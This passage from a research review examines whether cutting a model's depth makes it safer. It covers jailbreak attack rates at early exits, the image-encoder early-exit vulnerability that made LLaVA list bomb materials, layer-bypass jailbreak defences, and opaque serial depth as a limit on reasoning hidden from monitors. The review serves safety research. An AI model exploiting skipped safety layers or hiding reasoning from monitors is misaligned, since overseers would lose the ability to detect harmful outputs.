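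Trying a small version of an intervention may predict its effects better than mapping which layers matter. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast what happens when researchers push a model's hidden states in a chosen direction. Knowing where the model represented the information added little to the forecasts, but the response to a weak push predicted the response to stronger ones fairly well, with AUROC scores of 0.80 to 0.83 in three models. For depth reduction, the equivalent would be to remove a few layers and see how the shortened model responds to harmful and harmless prompts.

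## What ordinary abilities need from the later layers

A model that runs fewer layers loses some of its ordinary ability, and how much it loses depends on the task. Many models can lose a quarter of their layers and still do well on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but the same cut can ruin their arithmetic, code and long written reasoning.

### What the later layers do

Later layers depend less on previous tokens than lower layers do. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, showed this by changing the hidden states of every token except the current one, in four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. In one test, they asked for the capital of Italy but replaced the hidden state for "Italy" with the state for "France" from another prompt. When they did this in the lower layers, the models answered "Paris". When they did it in the top third, the models still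 answered "Rome", apparently because the last token's hidden state already contained the necessary information.

In another test, they froze the states of earlier tokens at a chosen layer and gave all higher layers copies of those states. (Early-exit systems use the same trick to fill gaps in the KV cache.) On the capitals questions, models did as well as usual when the freeze began about halfway up. Results varied more between models when the answer had to come from a paragraph in the prompt. Llama 2 7B still worked with a freeze from about layer 20 of 32, but Mistral 7B needed normal processing up to layer 30.

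Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the lower layers gather information from other tokens and the upper layers mostly process it within the current token. Arithmetic was an exception. When they skipped the attention part of the upper layers, a model trained for maths fell to chance on sums as simple as 1 + 2 + 3, wherever the skipping began. The freezing and swapping tests don't show that a model can do without its upper layers, because the current token still passed through every layer.

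Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested that more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by skipping single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the model computed for later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers also depended little on one another, and they seem to adjust the next word's probabilities separately.

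If harder problems needed longer chains of computation, one would expect the deeper layers to matter more for them. Csordás and colleagues checked this with a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is the effect that skipping layer l has on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the number of steps in a factual question or with the difficulty of a maths problem, although they used only 20 examples at each level.

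They also trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the larger 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. If so, an operator couldn't remove its extra layers from the top without losing some ability. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models across different sizes, kinds of training and tasks, though its measures were somewhat unstable.

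### Why multiple-choice scores survive a cut

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from several models and tested them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 45 to 55% of the layers from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 or 20% from Qwen models. Then it dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. On GSM8K, however, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as they removed any layers.

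Part of the explanation is that models look up facts early and often have more than one way to do it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for a minimal set of layers that could process the name and still lead the model to answer "German", while the other layers received the state for a different person, such as Bill Gates. If any layer was dropped from the set, the model no longer gave that answer.

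On average, Llama 3.1 8B needed about five of its first six layers and Qwen3 8B about seven of its first nine. In roughly 80% of cases, the search also found a second set of layers that worked. These alternative sets were longer and reached about the 15th layer in Llama and the 19th in Qwen. A cut that disables one set may therefore leave another intact, though Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the alternatives in normal operation. The search covered only the tokens of the name. The last token still ran through all the layers, so a model stopped at layer 6 might be unable to state a fact it had already looked up.

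The measured effect of deleting a layer also depends on how answers are scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions while deleting one layer at a time. When they compared the probabilities of the listed options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and late layers also caused large drops in score. The first method requires only that the right option be more probable than the other three, so a damaged model can be marked correct even if the word it would have written is none of the four.

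Longer answers also give a damaged model more chances to fail. Suppose removing layers makes the model go irreversibly wrong at one token in a thousand. The chance of producing n tokens without such an error is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.03% for 8,192. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors aren't independent and models sometimes correct them.

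Length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 70B also kept its MMLU score under moderate cuts when it wrote out reasoning before answering, though it started from a lower score (about 43% instead of 69%). A multiple-choice format also doesn't guarantee that a score will hold up. Gromov and colleagues found that scores declined immediately on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Song and colleagues found that the later layers hardly mattered for HellaSwag, but they removed only one layer at a time, from a different model.

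A better guide may be how much the model must process the information it recalls. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses this to place tasks on a continuum from plain recall to reasoning, which transforms the recalled information.

### Arithmetic, code and long reasoning

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and measured how much ability further training could restore. They trained the shortened models on answers written by the full ones. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require written answers.

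They then gave shortened models an easier route back, by retraining all the weights on GSM8K's own practice problems:

| Model | GSM8K, all layers | After removing layers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Some of the loss was in basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", which need only a one-digit answer. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% when a quarter of the layers were removed, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. In one longer problem, a shortened model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Shortened models also made mistakes with brackets when writing code. Summaries of news articles suffered less, at least when only one layer was missing.

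More training doesn't necessarily restore the abilities a model loses when layers are removed. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. Its developers reported better results, but only after extra training stages that the public version hasn't had.

Removing layers harms long chains of reasoning even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, which can take thousands of tokens to solve. Removing one layer lowered its score sharply, and removing 10% of the layers brought it close to zero, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. With two or three layers missing, the model also no longer gained much from being allowed 8,192 tokens of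 reasoning instead of 512. Training on 10,000 worked solutions helped but left it well short of the original model.

The shortened models often got stuck in loops. One, with a single layer missing, kept repeating the true but unhelpful statement that 17 divides 83521 − 17. Choosing which layers to skip while the model runs may not prevent this. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) describes two such methods that made a reasoning model repeat itself until it ran out of space, at a pruning ratio of only 20%.

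An operator who used only MMLU to test an assistant running fewer layers could easily miss these losses. The assistant might answer factual questions as well as before but be unable to finish a long task.

### A two-step question in a short and a long stack

Within a single pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. Even two-step questions can run into this limit.

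Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. To find the layer at which each name became available, they inserted hidden states into a second prompt that led the model to describe what each state represented. They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. The table gives the average layer at which they first detected each step in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B.

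| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" is readable at the token "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves from "Imagine" to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| "Yoko Ono" is readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

(The names stand for the corresponding answers in all the questions. The method didn't detect every step in every question, so the averages don't trace a single typical case.)

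With all 32 layers, the model might identify Lennon at layer 9, pass this to the last token at layer 10 and identify his wife, Ono, by layer 14. In the cases where Biran and colleagues could detect it, feed-forward networks began to promote the final word only at about layer 28. If the model stopped after layer 12, it would have identified Lennon but not Ono, so it could fail this question even if it could still name the performer of "Imagine". If it stopped after layer 20, Ono would be in the hidden state, but the output step might still rank another word first.

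The averages for wrong answers suggest why a full model can also fail. In those cases, information left the token "Imagine" at about layer 7, before that token's state clearly represented Lennon. Timing also matters if only certain layers hold the knowledge needed for the second step. For example, if only layers 10 to 14 store who is married to whom, the model can use them if it identifies Lennon at layer 9 but not if it identifies him at layer 16. More layers would help only if a later one could do the same lookup.

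To test this, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. This corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, so a fixed rule for choosing the pair would do worse. The result is still good evidence that some of these failures come from running out of suitable layers. Others may have a different cause, since *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that models often retrieve the middle answer and then fail to use it in higher layers.

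If models run on a roughly fixed schedule, these results can be reconciled with the finding that harder questions don't use deeper layers. A two-step question that doesn't fit the schedule would then fail without using the remaining layers.

### Writing as a substitute for depth

The main theoretical objection to depth limits is that they apply to each token separately. A late layer can't send its result back to an early layer in the same pass, but the model can write the result down and use it in later passes. For example, a model may be too shallow to name the wife of the performer of "Imagine" in one pass. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", it can start looking up Lennon's wife from the first layer, so it could answer the question over several passes.

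Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula that shows how little text this takes. They count the longest chain of simple operations in one pass of a standard transformer as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's vector, S is the number of tokens in the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add n numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ n rounds.

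A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens can perform up to 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496 steps in sequence per token. With 24 layers, the limit is 1,872. Over 100 written tokens, the full model can perform up to 249,600 steps, and the shorter model needs 134 tokens to match that. In principle, then, writing a third more tokens can offset the removal of a quarter of the layers.

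Making up for missing layers by reasoning over more tokens is harder in practice, because a token carries much less information than a hidden state and because removing layers from a trained model damages the reasoning needed to compensate. A model trained from the start with fewer layers wouldn't have that damage. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a shallow model can't work out a harmful plan. If the model can still reason at length about ordinary problems, it can probably do so about harmful ones. It might also come to obey an injected instruction over many tokens, as Wen and colleagues suggest reasoning models may do.

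Complexity theory doesn't settle how shallow a model would need to be. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of very low depth can't solve certain planning problems. But such results describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so they don't give the number of layers a particular plan needs.

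### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning in text helps safety because a person or another model can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through something interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as interpretable, so the chain starts again at each token. They calculate that this chain has at most 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B, however long the answer. If a model instead passed its final hidden state back to itself without writing anything, the chain would grow each time it did so.

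Another reason to limit depth is that fewer layers leave less room for hidden reasoning between one written token and the next, whether or not any harmful behaviour sits in the late layers. Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque depth, by their version of the measure, has grown slowly in open models and does not exceed 17,000 in any open model with written reasoning. Developers have mostly made models write more instead. Models that loop through the same layers could change this, because each extra loop adds opaque depth.

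OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early sign. Its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the monitoring difficulty is unclear, but they consider it plausible that Astra is still two or three times as deep as the models just before it and that this contributes to the difficulty.

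Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, which may be far more than the model actually does. If Csordás and colleagues are right that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the prediction of the next word, removing some of those layers would lower opaque serial depth considerably but reduce hidden reasoning very little.

Opaque depth also depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them in repeated passes. Its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable if it came from training on human text, even if later training garbled it. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate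 opaque depth before training a model, and they recommend separately measuring how well people can monitor what the model writes.

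## Answering from an intermediate layer

Few researchers have measured how safe a language model's answers are when it is stopped partway through its layers. In their tests, early exit limited the damage from mistaken examples and made Llama 3 8B much harder to jailbreak. But it gave Llama 2 7B little protection, and Llama 3 may have resisted attacks mainly because exiting early left it bad at answering anything.

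### Exiting early when the examples are wrong

GPT-J did better on wrongly labelled prompts when Halawi and colleagues zeroed its late layers, but they had to find the right cutoff for each model. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) used the model's confidence to choose which layer to answer from. They tested this on eight classification tasks with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and versions of both trained with LayerSkip.

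At each layer, the system applies the output step and finds the highest probability among the permitted answers. It returns the answer from the first layer where that probability reaches a threshold λ. If the probability doesn't reach λ at any layer, the full model answers the question without the examples.

To choose λ, Wynn and colleagues compare two losses on a set of calibration prompts:

excess loss = loss with the examples, using early exit − loss without the examples, at full depth.

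If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the excess loss is +1 when the examples make a right answer wrong and −1 when they correct a wrong one. A statistical procedure then picks a threshold that keeps the expected excess loss below a chosen tolerance.

Schuster and colleagues used a similar procedure for CALM but counted every negative loss as zero. Suppose answering early spoils 40 answers out of 1,000 and corrects 90. The average excess loss is −0.05, a clear benefit, but setting the negative values to zero makes it +0.04. An operator with a tolerance of 0.03 would then reject a threshold that helps. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the losses so that corrected answers still count, which made their system more than 50% faster than the older approach.

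When the examples were wrong, early exit beat the full model on most tasks and over a wide range of thresholds. Some thresholds also kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples.

This is the most favourable result for early exit so far, but it covers a narrow kind of harm. The guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker would try to make them different. The method treats the full model's answer to a question without examples as safe, so it would not correct a model that helps with harmful requests even when given no examples. Wynn and colleagues also tested longer answers, using questions about a passage, but they allowed exits only from layer 16 onward because earlier layers produced poor text.

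### How Balcony trains its exits

Stopping an ordinary model early usually makes its output much worse. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* reports that skipping layers degrades a pretrained model much less than exiting early does. Balcony, which Jamialahmadi and colleagues built for speed, addresses this problem by adding a separate trained layer at each exit.

At exit 15, for example, the hidden state from layer 15 passes through one extra transformer layer, a normalisation step and the model's usual output matrix, so this exit runs 16 layers in total. The extra layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer, which already produces vectors that the output matrix can use. Starting from random weights worked less well, and so did adding only an attention part or only a feed-forward network.

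Training then adjusts the extra layer so that its predictions match the full model's. For each token of the training text, it reduces

KL = Σ p_full(v) · log(p_full(v) / p_exit(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the exit and the full model give identical probabilities. This is the same idea as the tuned lens, with a whole transformer layer as the translator.

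Jamialahmadi and colleagues keep the original model frozen. When they trained its weights along with the exits, most of the exits got worse. With Llama 3 8B, the shallowest exit ran 1.9 times as fast as the full model, and its average score on five ability tests fell from 74.3 to 63.2.

Balcony suits a safety experiment because the operator sets one exit for the whole text, which avoids the complications of token-level exit.

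### Attack success at each exit

Najmuldeen and Mousavi used Balcony to add exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. They attacked every exit and both full models with GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. They took 50 requests from each of two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and ran each attack for 150 steps.

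The table sets their attack success rates beside two ability scores. (Guessing would score about 0.25 on either test.) The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the 50 requests with Wilson's formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the success rate, n is 50 and z is 1.96.

| Model | Exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MMLU | HellaSwag |
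|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 4% (1–13%) | 2% (0–10%) | 0.310 | 0.519 |
| | 18 | 12% (6–24%) | 0% (0–7%) | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| | 21 | 12% (6–24%) | 12% (6–24%) | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| | Full (32) | 28% (17–42%) | 28% (17–42%) | 0.621 | 0.792 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 36% (24–50%) | 46% (33–60%) | 0.369 | 0.630 |
| | Full (32) | 44% (31–58%) | 54% (40–67%) | 0.409 | 0.760 |

Llama 3's exit 15 resisted nearly every attack, but its MMLU score was close to chance. Exit 18 best supports using early exit as a safety measure, because it scored almost as well as the full model on MMLU and attacks succeeded on only 6 of the 100 requests, compared with 28 for the full model.

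Exit 18 did much worse on other tests, though. It lost 39% of the full model's margin over guessing on HellaSwag, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 0.777 to 0.573. MMLU scores also hold up unusually well when a model is shortened, as the experiments on layer removal showed. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used only multiple-choice tests of ability, so their scores don't show whether exit 18 could write a usable email or a working program.

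In Llama 2, running fewer than half of the layers made little difference. Attacks succeeded on 41 of the 100 requests at exit 15 and 49 at full depth, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The samples are also too small to support some of the comparisons within Llama 3. On HarmBench alone, the difference between exit 18 and the full model could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). On AdvBench the difference is almost certainly not chance, since no attacks succeeded at exit 18 and 14 succeeded on the full model. Across both collections, the success rate is 6% (3–12%) at exit 18 and 28% (20–37%) at full depth, so the drop is probably real. The difference between exits 15 and 18 is only three requests out of 100, which could be chance.

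These intervals cover only the choice of requests. Another run of the attack, or another set of trained exits, might give different rates.

### Safe exits or weak ones

Several features of this experiment make it hard to tell whether the exits resisted harmful requests or simply couldn't answer them.

It isn't clear that the models had learned to refuse. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe the original model as safety-aligned, but they say they used pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and don't mention the chat versions. A model with only pretraining hasn't been trained specifically to refuse, so the experiment probably can't show whether refusals survive an early exit. When an attack on such a model fails, the model may just have continued the text unhelpfully.

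They also report no success rate without the attack, so the full Llama 3 model might have answered some of that 28% of requests with no added tokens. For comparison, *SafeDepth*, which used a different judge, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.77% of HarmBench requests at full depth with no optimised suffix. Exit 15 had about the same rate under attack, but Najmuldeen and Mousavi report no refusal rates, so its refusal gap is unknown.

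Najmuldeen and Mousavi gave both models the same exit layers, training text and training objective, and conclude that exit training can't explain why Llama 3 resisted attacks so much better. But the same training can produce good exits in one model and poor ones in another, and a comparison with the original Balcony results suggests that it did here. The table gives scores on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge. Judging by their parameter counts, the smallest and largest of Jamialahmadi and colleagues' shortened models correspond to exits 15 and 21.

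| Exit | Llama 2, original Balcony | Llama 2, jailbreak study | Llama 3, original Balcony | Llama 3, jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| 21 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 69.5 |
| Full (32) | 78.1 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

The Llama 2 exits score within a point of the originals, but the Llama 3 exits score 8 to 12 points lower. A difference in scoring is unlikely to explain this gap, because the full models' scores agree closely. The Llama 3 exits, which resisted the attacks, therefore seem to have been poorly trained, and better-trained ones might have been easier to jailbreak.

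Both groups trained their exits on Cosmopedia V2, a collection of machine-written textbooks, articles and stories. An exit that imitates the full model well on that kind of prose could still handle a user's request poorly, particularly one that ends in a string of strange tokens. A simple check would be to give every exit the same harmless requests and rate the written answers.

The attack has a similar problem. GCG searches for added tokens that reduce

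loss = −log p(an agreeable opening, given the request and the added tokens).

After 150 search steps on Llama 3, the loss was about three times as high at exit 15 as at full depth. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallower exits are harder to attack, which is true for this search. But a weak model tends to give any particular sentence a low probability, so it may be just as hard to steer toward a harmless target sentence. Running the same search with harmless targets would test this.

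The search at exit 15 had largely levelled off by the end, so more steps might not have helped much. A different attack could still do better, such as PAIR, which doesn't need the model to produce one exact opening. Running one attack for a fixed number of steps only measures how well an exit resists that attack, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi acknowledge that stronger attacks remain to be tested.

They offer two readings of their own results. On one, Llama 3's shallow exits look robust because little ability to follow instructions has formed by that depth. On the other, the low success rate can't just reflect a broken model, because the exits still score well on ordinary questions. In support of the second reading, they added the attack strings to multiple-choice questions and found that most scores barely changed. (The main exception was Llama 2 on ARC-Easy, which fell from 0.617 to 0.482 at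 exit 15.)

That test shows only that the added tokens don't usually break the model. Llama 3's exit 15 scored 0.310 on MMLU, which suggests that it couldn't answer well in the first place.

The same data contain a better argument for the second reading. Llama 3's exit 21 and Llama 2's exit 15 have nearly equal scores on HellaSwag (0.635 and 0.630) and ARC-Easy (0.611 and 0.617). Yet attacks succeeded on 12 of 100 requests at the Llama 3 exit and 41 of 100 at the Llama 2 exit, so the abilities these two tests measure can't fully explain the difference. The two exits could still differ in how well they write, and the full Llama 3 model was already harder to attack than the full Llama 2 model.

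Low ability therefore seems the most likely explanation at exit 15. The explanation for exits 18 and 21 remains open, and finding it would require chat-tuned models, a test without the attack, and some measure of the written answers.

### Early exits in image encoders

Exiting early can also make a model less safe. The clearest demonstration comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In LLaVA-1.5, a 24-layer image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts them into a form the language model can use, and a 32-layer language model processes them along with the user's text. The vectors normally come from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

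In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) passed the language model the output of earlier image encoder layers instead of the usual one. The language model still ran in full. Each prompt paired a harmful written request with a harmless picture, such as a city skyline. LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb when it received the usual layer's output, but began listing materials when it received the output of layer 15.

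The researchers call this vulnerability ICET ("Image enCoder Early-exiT") and also found it in LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They also trained LLaVA-1.5 to resist it. The table gives results before and after that training, averaged over bands of eight encoder layers. The harm rates are for answers to one set of 100 prompts, judged by Llama Guard (an automatic safety classifier) and, for a sample of the answers, by three volunteers. Accuracy is measured on ordinary questions about pictures.

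| Encoder layers | Llama Guard, before | Llama Guard, after | Volunteers, before | Volunteers, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 24.9% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 20.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 12.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |

The last band includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, so these averages don't isolate how much harm an early exit adds.

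Llama Guard rated the earliest exits the most harmful, but the volunteers rated them the least harmful, both here and on a second set of prompts. Broken text probably explains much of the difference. Bachu and colleagues report that exits from the first layers sometimes produce incomplete or incoherent replies, and that Llama Guard once marked a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. It also flagged a reply from layer 7 in which the model claimed it could make a bomb but gave no instructions.

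The volunteers' ratings are more believable, although each volunteer rated only 200 answers across all the settings, so every percentage is based on a small number of answers. The ratings suggest that exiting at the earliest layers makes the answers too confused to help anyone much, while exiting later lets the model write coherent, harmful answers. An operator who looked only at these ratings might choose one of the first eight layers as the safest, but the model would then answer only a quarter of ordinary picture questions correctly.

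There are two explanations for why the exits weaken safety. In Bernstein (2025), *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, a news article from the University of California, Riverside, senior author Amit Roy-Chowdhury says that some skipped layers "turn out to be essential for preventing unsafe outputs", which could suggest that the missing layers themselves provide the protection. The paper itself attributes the weakening to a mismatch. Safety training taught the language model to refuse when it received picture vectors from one particular encoder layer, and it did not learn to refuse when the vectors came from a different layer.

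The repair supports the second account, because it reduced the harm without restoring any encoder layers or changing their weights.

### Training a model to refuse at a chosen exit

Bachu and colleagues adapted a standard method of training on human preferences. They feed the language model a harmful request together with the picture vectors from one chosen encoder layer, and let it write a reply. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the reply. Training then changes the language model to increase

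score − η · KL(new model ‖ original model),

where the KL term measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the original's, and η sets how much that counts. The penalty discourages the model from losing its ordinary abilities while it learns to refuse. The image encoder stays frozen.

On the prompts in the table, the average harm rate, as measured by Llama Guard, fell from 64.6% to 38.0%. Training the model to copy example answers, the more common approach, reduced it only to 55.1%. Accuracy on picture questions hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. On 150 harmless prompts, some of which sounded dangerous, the average refusal rate fell slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

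The volunteers still judged about 17% of the retrained model's answers to the same prompts harmful, and training barely changed the reply to at least one drug-related request at layer 17. Bernstein's claim that the retrained model reliably refused dangerous requests is therefore too strong. Results were better on a different set of harmful prompts, where Llama Guard's average fell from 50.6% to 10.5%.

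The repair also works on only one exit at a time. Each encoder layer represents pictures differently, and Bachu and colleagues expect that training for all of them at once could weaken the protection at each and reduce the model's ordinary ability. A service that changes its exit with demand would therefore need safety training and testing for every exit it uses. An operator who wanted early exit purely as a safeguard could train just one exit.

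None of these studies tested the equivalent for a language model's own exits. Balcony's training objective could in principle work for this, because an exit trained to imitate a chat-tuned model on conversations and harmful requests, as well as on textbooks, would have examples of refusals to imitate.

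## Skipping or removing chosen layers

Skipping or removing layers usually leaves a model's last layers in place, so the output step still receives the kind of vector it was trained on. An operator can also leave out only the layers that seem to cause harm. One study used this method to block most jailbreaks on a model that had lost its ability to refuse. But ordinary chat models almost always became less safe when researchers skipped or removed layers.

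### Bypassing layers that react to a jailbreak

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, built a defence that selects which layers to leave out for each prompt. They first look for patterns in the hidden states that distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. At each layer, they stack the hidden states of N prompts, each T tokens long, into a block of N × T × d numbers, where d is the length of a token's vector. They then approximate this block, or tensor, as a sum of 20 simple components:

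X(n, t, k) ≈ a₁(n) b₁(t) c₁(k) + … + a₂₀(n) b₂₀(t) c₂₀(k).

Here X(n, t, k) is the k-th number in the vector for token t of prompt n. Each component has a pattern c across the vector, and b and a give the pattern's strength at each token position and in each prompt. This method, called CP decomposition, reduces prompt n to 20 numbers at each layer, a₁(n) to a₂₀(n). A simple classifier learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using those numbers.

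For a new prompt, the system does the following at each layer:

1. Measure how strongly each of the 20 patterns appears in the layer's output. Call the result z.
2. Calculate the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b)), where w and b come from training the classifier.
3. If p is above 0.7, bypass the layer. Otherwise run it as usual.

If w · z + b is 1.2 at some layer, p is 0.77 and the system skips that layer. If w · z + b is 0.5, p is 0.62 and the layer runs.

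Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with its refusals deliberately disabled. They argue that it would be hard to tell whether the bypass or the original safety training had stopped an attack on an ordinary chat model. They used 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers reviewed the ambiguous cases.

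Bypassing whole layers blocked 78 of the jailbreaks and preserved 94 of the harmless answers, compared with 61 and 92 for bypassing only the attention parts. Because there were so few prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the whole-layer results are wide, at 69–85% for blocked jailbreaks and 88–97% for preserved answers, using the same formula as for the early exits.

The main problem is that Kadali and Papalexakis count a jailbreak prompt as blocked whenever the answer isn't harmful, even if the text is truncated, repetitive or incoherent. They don't say how many of the 78 answers were of this kind. The number could be large, because a model that can't refuse has few other ways to avoid giving a harmful answer. Incoherent text does stop the attacker, but EEG-Defender's stock refusal would do the same without confusing a user whose prompt set off a false alarm.

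The 94% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A harmless prompt that the classifier doesn't flag runs through every layer, so the figure mostly measures how rarely the classifier raises a false alarm. It doesn't show that a model with missing layers can still do useful work.

The researchers also don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked without the bypass. If 15 would have failed anyway, the bypass stopped only 63 of the remaining 85. They don't compare it with bypassing the same number of random layers, which might disrupt the answers just as well. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks stand out doesn't necessarily cause the harmful answer.

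The attacks were mostly personas and instructions to ignore the rules, and none were optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR. The jailbreaks used for training came from the same public collection as those used for testing. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked impose a persona and repeat it throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis note that an attack could succeed by spreading its influence over many layers, so that no single layer reaches the threshold.

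### Chat models that skip layers for speed

The abliterated model already had no refusals, so that experiment can't show whether a model still refuses when layers are missing. *SafeDepth* tests this on chat models using several existing methods, all designed for speed.

In *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (2025), Luo, Wang and Yan introduced FlexiDepth, which uses a small router to decide which layers each token skips. They report that it skips 8 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B without losing benchmark performance. In the version that *SafeDepth* tested, the router can skip only layers 17 to 32. Luo, Wang and Yan's *DiffSkip* (2025) skips only feed-forward networks, depending on how much the layer's attention part changed the token's vector.

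Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, remove layers permanently. They give each layer a score,

Block Influence = 1 − cosine similarity between the layer's input and output,

and delete the layers with the lowest scores. LaCo merges layers instead of deleting them. *SafeDepth* used both methods to reduce Llama 3 8B from 32 layers to 24. Router-Tuning, the last method, skips whole layers, attention parts or feed-forward networks, and was applied to a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

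In the table, the human jailbreaks are harmful requests from HarmBench placed inside jailbreak prompts that people wrote. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The loop rate is the share of answers that got stuck repeating themselves, measured on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, human jailbreaks | False refusals, XSTest | Loop rate | GSM8K |
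|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all layers | 8.33% | 9.00% | 4.40% | 0.00% | 70.36% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 55.44% | 12.00% | 4.17% | 65.66% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 45.56% | 12.00% | 91.67% | 63.28% |
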